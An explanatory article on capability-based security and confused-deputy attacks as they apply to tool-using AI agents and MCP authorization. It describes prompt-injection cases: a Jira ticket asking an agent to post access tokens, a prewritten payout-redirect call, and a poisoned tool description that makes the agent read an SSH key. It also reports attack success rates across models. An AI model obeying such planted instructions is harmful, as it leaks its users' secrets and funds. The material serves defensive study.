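# Ambient Authority and Capability-Based Security for Tool-Using AI Agents

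## What ambient authority, capabilities and the confused deputy are

Capability-based security controls what a program may do by giving it a capability for each file, device or service it needs. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. On most laptops and servers, a program instead runs under an account and may do whatever that account may do, just by naming a resource and an operation. This kind of permission is called ambient authority. It comes from the account the program runs under, and the program never has to present it.

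Operating system designers have long studied the choice between the two arrangements. It has recently come up in AI because of agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or sending a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. An agent usually works with standing credentials. It also reads text from strangers, who can plant instructions that the model follows as if its user had written them (prompt injection). The weakness behind these attacks is much older than language models, and it is easier to see in a system that doesn't use one.

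### Opening a file by name

On Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, a program opens a file by calling `open()` with the file's name and the kind of access it needs, such as reading or writing. The operating system checks the file's permissions against the account under which the program runs, then either opens the file or refuses. The program does not choose a credential to present. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses this call as its example of ambient authority, which it defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user" (the "user" here is the program). It compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by magic for anyone it deems worthy. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) credits the term to Miller and Dean Tribble.

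This matters mainly when a program works for more than one party. A program may hold one permission from its operator and another from the person using it. When it calls `open()`, it can't specify which permission to use, and the operating system checks only whether the program's permissions cover the request. A program that manages authority from several sources is called a deputy. It becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its own authority for a party that lacks that authority.

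### Hardy's compiler

The name "confused deputy" comes from an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy told it as "a nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's programmers then extended the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", a mark that let a program write to files in its own directory.

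The directory also held (SYSX)BILL, the billing records. A user who had learned that name ran the compiler and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license, and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Someone with no permission to touch the billing file destroyed it, even though every check passed and each check was sensible on its own. Users had good reason to choose where their output went, the compiler needed to write in SYSX, and the operating system applied its rule correctly.

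Hardy went through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse any output file outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the output code was older than the name SYSX, and a person with proper access to that directory might want output there. It could refuse the name (SYSX)BILL, but its programmers would then have to amend it whenever somebody added another sensitive file. The output code was correct when its author wrote it and became wrong when someone else added the license. Nobody could have discovered this without examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Each new exception also made the general rules for opening files longer, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

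One could also object that the compiler's license was too broad, since it needed to write one file and got a whole directory. This objection appeals to the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), state that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argue that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

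It's a good rule, and it would have saved the billing file, but it would not have fixed the compiler. If the license covered only (SYSX)STAT, a user could still name (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and wipe out the statistics. Miller and colleagues retell the story in a simplified form, in which the compiler has to write to BILL because recording charges is part of its job. Removing that permission would break the compiler, so it has exactly the access it should have and still uses it for the wrong purpose.

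Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a system call to "switch hats", which let a program choose between its own authority and its user's. A request to open (SYSX)BILL under the user's authority would then fail, as it should. This worked for the compiler, but some programs turned out to need more than two hats, there were permissions other than file access to handle, and the changes spread through the whole system.

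The capability solution replaces file names with capabilities. The operator gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging text through the second. A user who holds no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the attack fails before the compiler does anything, and the compiler needs no code to detect it.

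Ordinary Unix can imitate this. A program refers to its open files by file descriptors, small numbers that stand for entries in a table only the operating system can alter. A set of University of Texas lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describes a version in which a separate launcher, with a limited task and limited ambient authority, opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The name check now uses the launcher's authority instead of the compiler's. If the launcher has no more access than the user, a request for the billing file fails at that check.

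### What a capability is and how a program gets one

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the term "capability" in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 history of capability-based computers. In their design for a shared computer, each computation runs with a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a stretch of memory or an input device, and records whether the computation may execute, read or write to it. A computation refers to an object by the position of its capability in the list. The system suspends a computation that refers to an entry that does not exist or tries to write through an entry that permits only execution.

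Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls a capability "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to the object it names. Systems make the ticket unforgeable in different ways. *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, the second part of their paper, describes a machine that adds one bit to every word of memory to mark whether the word is a capability or plain data. Only a special instruction that copies an existing capability can leave the bit on, and every ordinary write turns it off. A program therefore cannot create a capability by computing its value. Other systems use long strings of bits that outsiders cannot guess, an approach with a weakness discussed below.

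Miller and colleagues argue that the proper meaning of the word is the object-capability model, in which the capabilities are references from one software object to another and an object can act on another only by sending a message along such a reference. Suppose object A is to get a reference to object B. There are four ways:

- *Initial conditions.* A already holds the reference when the system starts.
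- *Creation.* A creates B, and at that moment holds the only reference to it.
- *Endowment.* Whatever created A held a reference to B and gave it to A at the start.
- *Introduction.* Some third object holds references to both A and B, and sends A the one to B.

Hardy's repaired compiler gets the statistics file by endowment and the debugging file by introduction. An object cannot acquire a reference by looking up a name in a public directory or by guessing, so two objects with no chain of references between them can never acquire one, whatever their code does. A reviewer can work out the most that an untrusted component might reach from its connections, without reading its code.

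A holder can also pass on a capability in a weaker form, but never a stronger one, which is called attenuation. Dennis and Van Horn's design already allowed a program to give a subordinate the right to execute a piece of code but not to read it. Semgrep describes a more modern case, in which someone with full access to a file system builds a small wrapper that accepts only read requests for a single subdirectory, then gives the recipient a reference to the wrapper, which the recipient cannot bypass.

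Linux "capabilities", a feature inherited from a draft Unix standard, are largely unrelated to the capabilities described here. They divide ambient authority into somewhat smaller pieces. One flag, for example, lets a program change the ownership of any file on the machine. This authority is ambient because the flag doesn't identify a particular file and the program doesn't select the flag when making a request.

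### Access-control lists and the claim of equivalence

The usual alternative to capabilities is the access-control list, in which each resource carries a list of the people or accounts that may use it and what each may do. When a program tries to write to a resource, the system looks up the responsible user's identifier in the resource's list and performs the write only if the matching entry permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the advantages of this arrangement. An owner can revoke someone's access by deleting one entry and can see who has access by reading the list.

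Many textbooks present the two designs as one thing seen from two sides. The standard picture is an access matrix, a table of users against resources. Miller and colleagues give a small one:

| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Storing the table by columns gives each file an access-control list, while storing it by rows gives each user a list of capabilities. Because the contents are identical, one view is that the choice is a matter of bookkeeping.

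Miller and colleagues call this the Equivalence Myth. They answer that the table is a snapshot, while a security system is a set of rules for moving from one snapshot to the next. The direction of the references also matters. An access-control list sits with the resource and points to users, so programs need a separate way to refer to the resource, such as a name that anyone can give whether or not they have access. The Tymshare user exploited this separation between naming a resource and having permission to use it. A capability points from the program to the resource, so it can both identify the resource and grant permission to use it.

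In practice, the lists name accounts, because running programs start and stop too quickly for anyone to keep lists of them up to date. Two programs that Alice starts therefore both count as Alice, and she has no convenient way to give one of them only the part of her access that it needs. Miller and colleagues admit that the matrix itself doesn't require this. But among the systems they knew of, every capability system treated each running program as a separate subject, and no access-list system did.

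A formal result supports them. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) defines a small programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks permission whenever code writes to a memory location. Under the capability rules, code may not even hold a write reference to a location it has no right to change. The paper proves that the access-control rules allow every run that the capability rules allow, and that the converse is false. For example, suppose a program may write to location 1 but not to location 2, and it stores a reference to location 2 inside location 1. The access-control rules let it finish because it never writes to location 2. The capability rules stop it because it may not hold that reference. Both sets of rules keep unauthorized code from writing directly, but they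 differ in what such code can pass to more privileged code, which is how confused deputies arise.

Hardy reported that his group had feared a capability system would fill most of its storage with capabilities, but that their systems were usually smaller than comparable access-list systems because one mechanism replaced many special-purpose ones. He was senior architect at Key Logic, whose product KeyKOS was a capability system, so this is a builder's account rather than a measurement. He also thought that designs that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the benefits.

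### Can anyone take a capability back?

The oldest complaint about capabilities concerns revocation, the withdrawal of access already granted. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, Doe gives Smith a capability to read a file, then realizes that the file contains confidential material. Smith has stored a copy of the capability somewhere Doe cannot find. Smith may also have given copies to other people without telling Doe, and Doe cannot identify them without searching the whole system. Doe's only sure remedy is to destroy the file, which also cuts off everyone Doe still trusts.

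Miller and colleagues reply with a construction that Redell described in 1974 in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*. Suppose Alice holds a capability for Carol and wants to lend Bob access. She creates two linked forwarding objects, gives Bob a reference to the front one, and keeps the back one. Messages that Bob sends to the front object pass through the back one to Carol, so he can use the front object as if it were Carol. To revoke access, Alice tells the back object to drop its reference to Carol. Bob still has his capability, but messages sent through it no longer reach Carol. Anyone Bob shared it with also loses that access, because he could only pass on his reference to the front object.

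Forwarders make revocation possible, but Saltzer and Schroeder's earlier, smaller objection to Redell's proposal still applies. Somebody has to set up forwarders systematically before the need arises, and they only slightly help an owner who wants to control or list the people who now have access. An access-control list lets the owner do both without planning ahead.

### Can a system keep capabilities from spreading?

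The other famous complaint is about confinement, which means letting a program work with data without being able to leak it. W. E. Boebert made the influential argument in 1984. Suppose a system has a secret level and a public level, and nobody at the secret level may write to the public one. Alice, at the public level, holds a capability to write to a public file, and she stores that capability in the file itself. Bob, at the secret level, may read public files, so he reads the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the file.

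Miller and colleagues accept the logic but reject its assumption that a capability can go wherever data can go. They point out that in nearly all capability systems, the machine or the programming language keeps capabilities separate from data. If Bob can read data from the public file but not capabilities, the attack fails at its second step. Alice also needs a reference to Bob before she can pass him anything. One can isolate a program by not connecting it to anything outside.

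Boebert's argument does succeed against systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, unless their designers add special protection. Without that protection, any channel that carries text also carries permissions, and the system cannot distinguish permissions from other text.

The USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished* in 2003, as Miller (2003) announced to a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread*. Jerry Leichter, in a message that Bill Frantz (2015) quoted and answered on a cryptography list, praised the paper but thought that as a polemic "it cheats a bit", because it answers claims that capabilities cannot do something by extending the model so that they can. The objection has some merit, since the forwarder is an addition, and a system whose programmers never use it has no revocation. But Redell's version was nearly thirty years old by 2003, so the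 forwarder was not invented to win the argument. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, fault the earlier impossibility proofs for assuming that the only way to control access was to rearrange who holds which reference.

### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Removing ambient authority lets programmers write a deputy that nobody can confuse, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Miller and colleagues imagine a deputy that holds separate keys for separate purposes but tries every key on a locked door until one works. That deputy is as easy to misuse as Hardy's compiler. A safe deputy has to keep track of what each permission is for.

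Rajani and colleagues found a deeper limit. They first gave what they believed to be the first formal definition of a program free of confused-deputy attacks. Consider every memory location that an attacker would like to change. For each one, at least one of two conditions must hold: either nothing the attacker does affects the final value there, or the attacker could have written that same value directly, without any deputy. (They exempt code whose programmer has marked it as acting on the attacker's input on purpose. The compiler's user does legitimately influence the bill, for instance, by submitting a longer program.)

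Hardy's attack violates the definition under access-control rules. Capability rules prevent it, but they don't prevent some other attacks. In the simplest of these, the deputy holds its own legitimate capability for a protected location and copies into it a value from a location the attacker can write to. The attacker controls what is written but not where. Rajani and colleagues compare this to a web server that passes a malicious query to a database it is authorized to use. In a subtler version, the attacker controls only a true-or-false value, which determines whether the deputy writes 41 or 42.

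They did prove that capabilities prevent every such attack if, roughly, the trusted code neither starts with nor can find in memory a write capability for anything that the attacker wants and cannot reach alone. They call this restriction extremely strong. A deputy that satisfies it holds nothing worth attacking, and a compiler that must write a billing file does not satisfy it. Their alternative was to label every value with a record of whose data had influenced it, and to block writes of attacker-influenced values to protected locations. When the labels also covered influence through branches, as in the 41-or-42 case, this ruled out all confused-deputy attacks in their language without needing the restriction, but it added work while the program ran.

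## How an ordinary agent comes to hold ambient authority

A language model takes in text and produces text, so by itself it can't overwrite a file or move money. An agent can do these things because a developer has written a program around the model. The agent's ambient authority lies in this program, which holds the passwords and access tokens and carries out the actions described in the model's output.

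### The agent loop

The program offers the model tools, which are ordinary functions such as searching a mailbox or sending an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle that most agents follow. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails about Project X and send the summary to their manager.

1. The program sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of every tool and the arguments it takes.
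2. The model produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a request that the program run a particular tool with particular arguments. Here it might request a mailbox search for "Project X".
3. The program runs the tool. The mail server accepts the search because the program is signed in as the user.
4. The program adds the result, here the text of the emails, to the conversation and returns to step 1. The loop ends when the model produces a reply instead of a tool call.

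The agent uses its credentials at step 3, and in the simplest agents nothing decides whether the call should be made. Costa and colleagues give eight lines of pseudocode for such an agent, as a baseline for FIDES, their own design, which attaches labels to data. When the model outputs a tool call, the baseline makes that call with the arguments the model supplied. It doesn't check on whose behalf it is acting. It also has no way to pass that information to the tool, because a tool in their formal model takes only the stored data and the arguments as inputs, and neither records who wanted the call.

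This works like opening a file by name on Unix. The model names an operation and a target, and the user's credentials apply automatically. Using a language model doesn't require this design. As Costa and colleagues point out, the application decides whether to run a call the model requests.

### Prompt injection as a confused deputy

The program keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each marked with a role such as user or tool, but it joins them into one string before the model reads them. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes the result as a single growing document to which the model always adds whatever text should come next. The program may add a note that a tool result is for information only, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat it that way.

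In the article's example, a company has set up Jira, a system for tracking work, to import support tickets from the public. An attacker files a ticket asking the reader to find any long strings beginning with "eyj", as a common type of access token does, and post them as a comment on the ticket. An employee then uses an agent to look through the tickets. The agent reads the request, finds the tokens in material the employee can see, and posts them where the attacker can read them.

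The attacker could file tickets and read public comments but could not read the company's secrets. The agent had access to those secrets and used it for the attacker. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." An agent whose access is used this way is a confused deputy.

### Where the comparison with Hardy's compiler breaks down

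Hardy's compiler kept each party's requests separate and lacked only a way to match each permission to the right file, which capabilities provide. A language model has to work out what it should do from text that several people may have written. *Silent Egress* (2026) argues that in the traditional cases it is unclear which party the deputy serves, while with an agent it is unclear what that party intended.

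For this reason, better credentials alone don't secure the agent. Suppose the developer of the email agent replaces its mail login with two capabilities, one for reading the user's inbox and one for sending mail to the user's manager. A planted instruction to forward messages to a stranger now fails, because the agent has no capability that reaches the stranger. But a planted instruction could still get the agent to put a false progress report in the summary, or to send the manager a private email unrelated to Project X. The attacker still controls what the agent sends, though no longer where it goes. Rajani and colleagues found this gap in their formal study. If the task also requires writing to an address that the agent must first find in the inbox, the developer has to grant a broader capability, which may let the agent reach the stranger again.

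*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, only for cases in which the user lacks a permission that the agent has. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the salary database asks an agent with administrative access to list everyone's salary. Running the query with the employee's own permissions prevents this. It wouldn't prevent the Jira attack, because the employee was allowed to read the secrets and post comments, and the attacker wanted to use exactly those permissions.

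*SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect permissions, therefore changes what the user may do in some of its paired cases and whether a document comes from an authenticated source in others. The agent can learn the first from the session's list of capabilities and the second from a label on the document. The email example supports the argument in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) that filtering out malicious text without limiting authority treats a symptom, and that limiting authority without modeling the influence of untrusted text deals with only part of the cause.

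### What three frameworks check before running a tool

Many developers build on a framework that supplies the loop. In June 2026 an independent researcher audited the public code of three of them, as Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, reports. LangChain (audited with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general-purpose frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payments company Stripe. The audit asked whether, once the model has produced a tool call, the code by default checks the actual argument values against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. (The "capability" in the title means a tool on the model's menu, not an unforgeable reference.)

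None of the three did. LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right types, and runs it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes along the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the available actions and the access key's scope. Within those limits, it forwards the model's choice of amount, currency, customer and redirect address. In effect, offering the model a tool authorizes it to use that tool with any well-formed arguments. A type check can reject a refund amount that isn't a number, but it can't detect whether the destination account belongs to a thief.

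The frameworks have a reasonable defense. A general-purpose library can't know which accounts a particular shop pays, and developers can add human approval or other checks themselves. Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings as design choices that leave authorization to the developer, not as specific vulnerabilities. The audit didn't examine Stripe's remote servers, which may do more.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent with a tool that changes which account receives a merchant's payouts, and connected the tool to a mock payment system. A prewritten model output contained a call to change the account to `acct_ATTACKER_999`. LangChain ran the call, and the payout account changed. The same thing happened in LlamaIndex.

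Because the model output was prewritten, the demonstration can't show how often a real model would make such a request. A companion test of 27 models measured this by planting instructions that presented the forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind a company might use for high volumes of work, attempted the action 60% of the time on average, against 19% for fifteen flagship models. Rates varied widely between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it. Wording mattered a lot in separate paired tests, where Gemma 3 12B ignored every crude injection but attempted the action in 57% of cases when the request looked like part of the job.

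### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a piece of ordinary software that sits between the model and the tools. It puts each proposed call through five stages:

- *Scope.* The tool must appear in the policy.
- *Authorization.* Arguments such as the destination account must be on a list of approved values.
- *Money ceiling.* A payment must be a finite number between zero and a set limit.
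- *Idempotency.* Where the policy demands it, the call must come with a trusted key that guards against repeated execution.
- *Default deny.* ScopeGate refuses any call that hasn't passed every other stage, including one that causes an error in the checking code.

The operator writes the policy, and no part of it may come from a model, even indirectly. Otherwise, an injection that changed the payout account could also add the new account to the approved list.

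ScopeGate blocked the payout change because the attacker's account wasn't on the list. It also blocked all 48 calls in a set designed to evade it with tricks such as invisible characters and misspelled tool names. That set had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as a payment amount because the comparison with the ceiling didn't catch it. In another test, which ran for 40 rounds, an attacking model saw the reason for each refusal and tried again. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized calls. It allowed all ten legitimate calls.

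These results are encouraging, but the tests were small and designed by ScopeGate's own author, and ten legitimate calls are too few to show much about how often it would interfere with real work. ScopeGate also suits payouts unusually well because a merchant knows its own account in advance, while an agent that books restaurants or answers strangers' emails doesn't know in advance whom it will deal with. ScopeGate checks the values in a call but not whose words led to it, so a refund requested by a planted instruction goes through if it is to an approved account and below the ceiling.

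### AgentDojo and its two measures

Many studies test these defenses on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates four workplaces with working tools and made-up data. It gives the agent 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. It also has a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Each attack case pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same workplace and plants the attacker's instructions where the agent is likely to read them. In a typical planted message, the attacker poses as the user and tells the model to do the attacker's task first.

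The first version of the AgentDojo benchmark had 629 attacked cases. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a page documenting a version of the benchmark for the Inspect testing framework, lists 14 attacker goals in the Workspace environment, up from 6. The eight added goals bring the total to 949 attacked cases.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
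| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes correctly, and researchers report it both with and without attacks. Ordinary code checks both outcomes by inspecting the simulated workplace after the run and, if the task calls for an answer, the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might fool the judge too.

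An agent can score well on utility while serving the attacker. *SecOPD* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B without defenses, under attack in the Slack environment, completed 72.4% of the user's tasks and 67.6% of the attacker's, so it must have done both in at least 40% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues' definition of utility under attack excludes runs with harmful side effects, but the checks don't always enforce this. In *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026), Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues found that 186 of 2,592 runs passed both the user's check and the attacker's.

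Other scoring errors make agents look less useful than they are. In the bill-paying task, the planted message replaced the payment details, so no agent could have paid the bill. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found this and other faults, including a check that failed an agent for sending the right message plus an extra one. After their corrections, GPT-4o's measured utility under attack, with no defense, rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

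Attack success rates can understate how vulnerable an agent is. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's exact goal. In an example from *AgentArmor* (2025), an attacker wants every unread email, and an agent that leaks only some of them counts as having resisted. The agent may also never see the planted text. Shahriyar and colleagues found that it appeared in only 1,089 of 2,592 attacked runs. They used small models that often failed the tasks even without an attack, so stronger agents may well see the planted text more often.

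The standard attacks are also weaker than those a determined person would use. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in Workspace, while a new one written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. On five attacker goals, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Stronger attacks also got past a defense built by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, in which a second model rewrites tool results to remove suspicious instructions. The defense cut attack success to zero on the standard test, but in the Slack environment, planted text disguised as harmless metadata and then attacks adapted to the defense together succeeded in 30% of cases.

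Scores from different setups are also hard to compare. With the same version of GPT-4o and the same type of attack, the attack success rate was 31.4% in Inspect Evals and 47.7% on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

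## How the Model Context Protocol authorizes access to tools

In the simplest agents, the developer writes the tools into the same program as the loop. Many agents now also use tools that other people write and run. They connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

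An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches a calendar. An MCP client is the part of the agent's program that connects to a server, retrieves its list of tools, and sends it the calls the model requests. The agent's program starts a local server as a separate process on the user's machine. A remote server runs on the network, where any stranger can send it requests, so it needs a way to decide whose to accept.

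### One authorization from start to finish

For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, a common standard that lets a person give one application access to an account elsewhere without sharing the password. An authorization server asks the user for consent and issues access tokens, which are strings the client sends with its requests. The MCP server's operator may run the authorization server, or it may be a separate service such as a company's login system.

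Suppose a user asks an agent to read a file through a remote server at `mcp.example.com`. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange goes like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply gives the address of a document about the server and the permission the request needs, here `files:read`. OAuth's word for such a permission is a scope.
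2. The client reads the document, which identifies the authorization server. It then fetches the authorization server's own description and records its identifier, known as the issuer.
3. The client obtains a client ID, which tells the authorization server which application is asking.
4. The client generates a random secret and computes a scrambled version of it. It opens the user's browser at the authorization server and passes along the scrambled version, the scope, and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
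5. The user approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code and, in most up-to-date systems, its issuer.
6. The client compares this issuer with the one it recorded. If they match, it sends the authorization server the code, the original secret and the MCP server's address.
7. The authorization server checks the secret against the scrambled version and returns an access token.
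8. The client repeats its first request with the token attached. The MCP server checks the token and runs the tool.

A thief who intercepts the code on its way through the browser can't exchange it for a token without the secret. But anyone who gets hold of the token itself can use it until it expires.

The client keeps the token and attaches it to every request it sends to that server, and the model takes no part in the authorization process.

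### A token taken to the wrong server

Suppose a company runs a payroll server and lets its staff use an outside weather server, and both servers accept tokens from the company's login system. When an employee's agent connects to the weather server, it must send its token, so the weather server's operator gets a copy. If the token shows only that the company's login system issued it for this employee, the operator can present it to the payroll server and perhaps read the employee's salary.

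MCP prevents this with audience binding. In steps 4 and 6, the client sends the server's address in the `resource` parameter, which comes from the OAuth extension RFC 8707. The authorization server writes this address into the token as its audience. The payroll server then finds the weather server's address there and must reject the token. MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards its client's token to another service.

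Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* says that the parameter binds tokens to their audience only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must send the parameter either way. If the authorization server ignores the parameter and issues a token with no audience, the payroll server must refuse the token unless it can confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it. Audience binding also does not stop a thief from using a stolen payroll token at the payroll server.

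### How the rules changed

The protocol reached this design in five revisions. The first did not require authentication, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, attribute to MCP's origins as a tool for connecting programs on a single machine.

| Revision | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None required |
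| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for remote servers, with the secret in steps 4 and 6; clients can register themselves |
| June 2025 | MCP servers become OAuth "resource servers", which check tokens that an authorization server issues; audience binding |
| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents become the preferred form of registration |
| July 2026 | Self-registration deprecated; clients must check the issuer |

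Much of the later work concerned step 3, registration. OAuth was designed for developers who knew which service their application would use and could register with it in advance, as software engineer Kenton Varda explains in a comment quoted by Willison (2025). But a user may add a server that the agent has never connected to. The March 2025 revision therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which the client sends the authorization server a description of itself and automatically gets an ID back. Varda says that "practically nobody" had implemented this before MCP.

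Letting any program register with an authorization server is a weakness because there is little reason to believe the program's description of itself. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 remote servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Many of the 325 flaws found in total could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. To make testing practical, the researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration, so servers that register clients by hand may have fewer flaws.

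With a client ID metadata document, the client's ID is a web address. The developer publishes a document there that gives the client's name and the addresses where the authorization server may send the user's browser in step 5. The authorization server fetches the document and refuses any other return address. An impostor can copy a well-known client's ID but can't receive codes at that client's website. This doesn't protect against impostors of clients that run on the user's machine, because any program there can pose as the client at the address `localhost`. The protocol's security guidance recommends an extra warning to the user in this case.

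The issuer check in step 6 guards against mix-up attacks. Suppose a client uses two authorization servers and an attacker controls one. The attacker tries to get the client to send the attacker's server a code that the honest server issued. The client can detect this if the response identifies the issuer. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must check the issuer if it is present, but authorization servers only "should" include it. If the issuer is missing and the server never announced that it would send one, the client proceeds. The specification's maintainers expect to make the issuer mandatory in a future revision.

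### Comparing the token with a capability

An MCP token with a proper audience is like a capability in that it permits the use of only one identified server. But the agent still has ambient authority over everything the token covers on that server, because the client attaches the same token whatever tool and arguments the model names.

Scopes can narrow this by separating reading from writing, or calendar tools from payment tools. They are poorly suited to limits that depend on the task. In the earlier example of an agent that emails a summary to the user's manager, a scope such as `mail:send` would cover every recipient. The specification lets a server consider a call's arguments when deciding which scopes to require, so a mail server could ask for an additional scope before sending anything outside the company. But MCP doesn't require a server to check each tool or argument, and a scope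 doesn't record whose words led to the call.

Scopes also tend to accumulate. According to the November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), general-purpose clients typically don't know enough about a service to choose among its scopes. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for all the scopes the server lists. When a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scope, and the client requests a new token covering both the old scopes and the new one. This spares the user from approving the same permission repeatedly, but an agent that needed to write one file in the morning may still be able to write files in the afternoon, while it reads email from strangers. The holder of a capability can make a weaker version for a smaller job, but an MCP client can't weaken its own token and would have to ask the authorization server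 for another.

According to the specification, local servers shouldn't use the OAuth procedure. They should take their credentials from the environment, the settings a process receives when it starts, which might include a password or an access key. The process normally runs under the user's account, so it can open any file the user can. This is defensible because a local server doesn't have to keep out strangers on the network, but it leaves the server with the ambient authority of any ordinary Unix program.

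Authorization is optional even for remote servers, and many operators leave it out. Of the 7,973 live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found, 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and addresses. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of internet-facing servers, found that 380 of 414 lacked OAuth, though some of these may have required a fixed token or key instead. In a wider pool of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that offered a way to run operating system commands without credentials.

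The July 2026 revision makes finer checks easier to add. Each request to a remote server must now carry the tool's name in an HTTP header, a labeled line ahead of the message. This lets a gateway, software that sits between clients and servers, authorize calls without reading the whole message, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Servers can also choose arguments to be copied into headers. A company could enforce its own policy at the gateway, and the research system AgentCap has an MCP gateway that checks capabilities, but MCP requires neither kind of check.

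The same revision removed sessions, which servers had used to keep track of a client between calls. A server that needs to keep state can instead create a handle, a string that the model passes back as an argument. If a server treats possession of a handle as proof of permission, the handle becomes a capability made of text. It then has the weakness that Boebert identified, because an attacker can plant an instruction telling the model to copy the handle into an email.

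### Tool descriptions from servers the user may not trust

OAuth controls which clients may use a server, but it does not limit what the server can send to the model. When a client asks for a server's tools, the server returns each tool's name, arguments and a description in ordinary language. The agent's program normally passes all of this to the model, so a malicious server can hide instructions in a description. The security company Invariant Labs disclosed this attack in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning.

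*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool called `security_check`, whose description says that the agent must read the user's private SSH key, a login credential, before any file operation. When the user later asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with a legitimate file tool. The poisoned tool never runs, so a rule against calling it wouldn't prevent this. The agent is a confused deputy because the file tool receives an ordinary request from a client with permission to make it.

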